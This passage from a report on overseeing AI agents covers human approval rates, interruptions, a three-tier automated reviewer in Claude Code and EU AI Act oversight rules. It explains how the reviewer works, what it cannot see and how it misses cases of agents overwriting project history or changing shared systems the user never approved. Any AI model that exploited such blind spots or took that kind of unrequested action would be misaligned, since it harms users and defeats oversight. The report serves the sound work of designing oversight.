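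The testers had none of their own work at risk, so they may have been less careful than people protecting their own files. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is a difference between groups of people, and those who had reached 50 requests may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its agent can work with fewer interruptions. But even if careful employees caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate, they would miss more than half of them. At a 13.6% catch rate, the threshold for approving refunds would rise from $220 to about $1,500, because most of the supervisor's time would be wasted.

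People seem to pay more attention when they review something larger than a single action. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of its requests to take single actions. Some of these rejections probably reflected preferences rather than errors. Still, an operator can make better use of people's time by asking them to approve a few plans or rules instead of hundreds of actions. The retailer could require a supervisor's approval before the agent changes its stored return policy, since one wrong entry affects every later decision that depends on it.

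### Watching and interrupting

Many experienced users stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong. In data on Claude Code from late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's messages.

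Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign that these users were still monitoring the agent. They may also have given it harder tasks, in which more went wrong. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases). In another 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

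This approach works only while someone is watching. Half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the length of the longest one in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. People were also less involved in complex work. On the public interface, 87% of calls for the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% for the most complex.

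An agent can also ask for help. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Such questions help when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but they are little help with a confident false belief. The refund agent has no doubts about its 30-day window, so it has no reason to ask.

### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer is a program or model that checks actions without getting tired. It can check all of them, before they take effect and at low cost. Claude Code now uses one by default for most individual and team customers. As Anthropic describes the original version, it works in three tiers:

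1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review, as do actions that the user's own narrow rules permit.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because people can inspect and undo them through version control.
3. A separate language model checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

The separate model follows more than 20 rules about what to block, such as mass deletions and changes to shared systems that the user didn't ask for. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to accept a bad decision. A quick first check is designed to block too much, and the model then checks each blocked action more carefully. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first check blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and the full process blocked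 0.4%.

An operator could have a person do the second check. If a quick model flagged 8.5% of the refund agent's decisions, the supervisor would review 17 a day, which would take about an hour and a half. The supervisor would see mostly doubtful cases instead of a long run of correct ones.

Anthropic designed its reviewer mainly to catch agents that take more initiative than the user wanted or misjudge what an action will affect. For example, an agent may treat a system that other people depend on as one used only for testing. The reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases of excessive initiative, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't give permission to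 overwrite the project's history.

In the later experiment with paid testers, the automated reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers blocked only six that it had allowed, so adding them to the automated reviewer would have raised the total to 943. The testers caught 13.6% of all the dangerous commands, but only 5% of those the automated reviewer missed. A second reviewer adds less protection than its overall accuracy suggests when both reviewers find the same cases hard.

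Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, the data came only from accounts that had agreed to share it, and a model judged the harm. The safety systems may also have flagged sessions in the two modes for different reasons, so the difference may not apply to sessions in general.

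An automated reviewer can share the agent's blind spots, as Claudius's manager did. Claude Code's reviewer also doesn't receive the output of the agent's tools, which helps protect it against hidden instructions but prevents it from checking many facts. A similar reviewer for the refund agent would receive the approval of a headphone return, but not the order record needed to check it. A simple program that reads the order record and the published policy would review refunds better.

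People still need to check the agent's work even with a good automated reviewer. Suppose the reviewer immediately catches 80% of the refund agent's mistaken models. A mistake that it misses then begins every 250 days instead of every 50, and the best interval between human reviews rises from 6.9 to 15.4 days. The remaining mistakes may also be harder for people to find, as they were for the testers, which would shorten the interval again. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

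For the refund agent, the different checks could fit together like this.

| Action or problem | Check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary refund decision | A program compares it with the policy, and a supervisor reviews samples |
| Refund that could lose more than $220 | A supervisor approves it before payment |
| Change to the agent's stored return policy | A supervisor approves it before the agent uses it |
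| Second payment for the same item on the same order | The payment software refuses it |
| Three identical failures, or twice the usual payments in a day | The software stops the agent and alerts a person |

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, has detailed rules on human oversight, but they cover only high-risk systems and most don't apply yet. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses, including some safety components, sorting job applications, managing workers, and credit scoring. It doesn't list a shop's refund decisions, so the refund agent is probably outside these rules. An agent that managed staff in the EU, as Luna did in San Francisco, would probably fall under them.

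The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems, or sell them under their own name, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. The law doesn't set a review interval, but it requires oversight to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it.

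The European Commission's *Article 26* requires companies that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, they must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

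A supervisor who approves hundreds of decisions a day without reading them is unlikely to provide the effective oversight the law describes. Six months of logs may also be too few if a mistake lasts longer, because the operator needs the record of the first affected decision to work out when the mistake began.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both articles, which were due to apply from August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, as in employment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended text, under which systems on the market before these dates generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and users of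 systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

Incident reporting has a different timetable. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets the following deadlines for providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident to the authorities.

| Incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
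| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

Providers may send an incomplete first report to meet these limits. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the postponement covers only the chapter that contains Articles 14 and 26. Article 73 is in another chapter, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed rules include those that define most high-risk systems, so it is unclear how many providers must report before December 2027.

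Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This duty does not apply to a retailer that builds an agent with such a model.

The time limits in Article 73 start when the provider or the user becomes aware of the incident. A company that takes three months to notice a mistake and reports it two weeks later has met the 15-day limit. The limit speeds up reporting but not discovery, which still depends on how often somebody checks.
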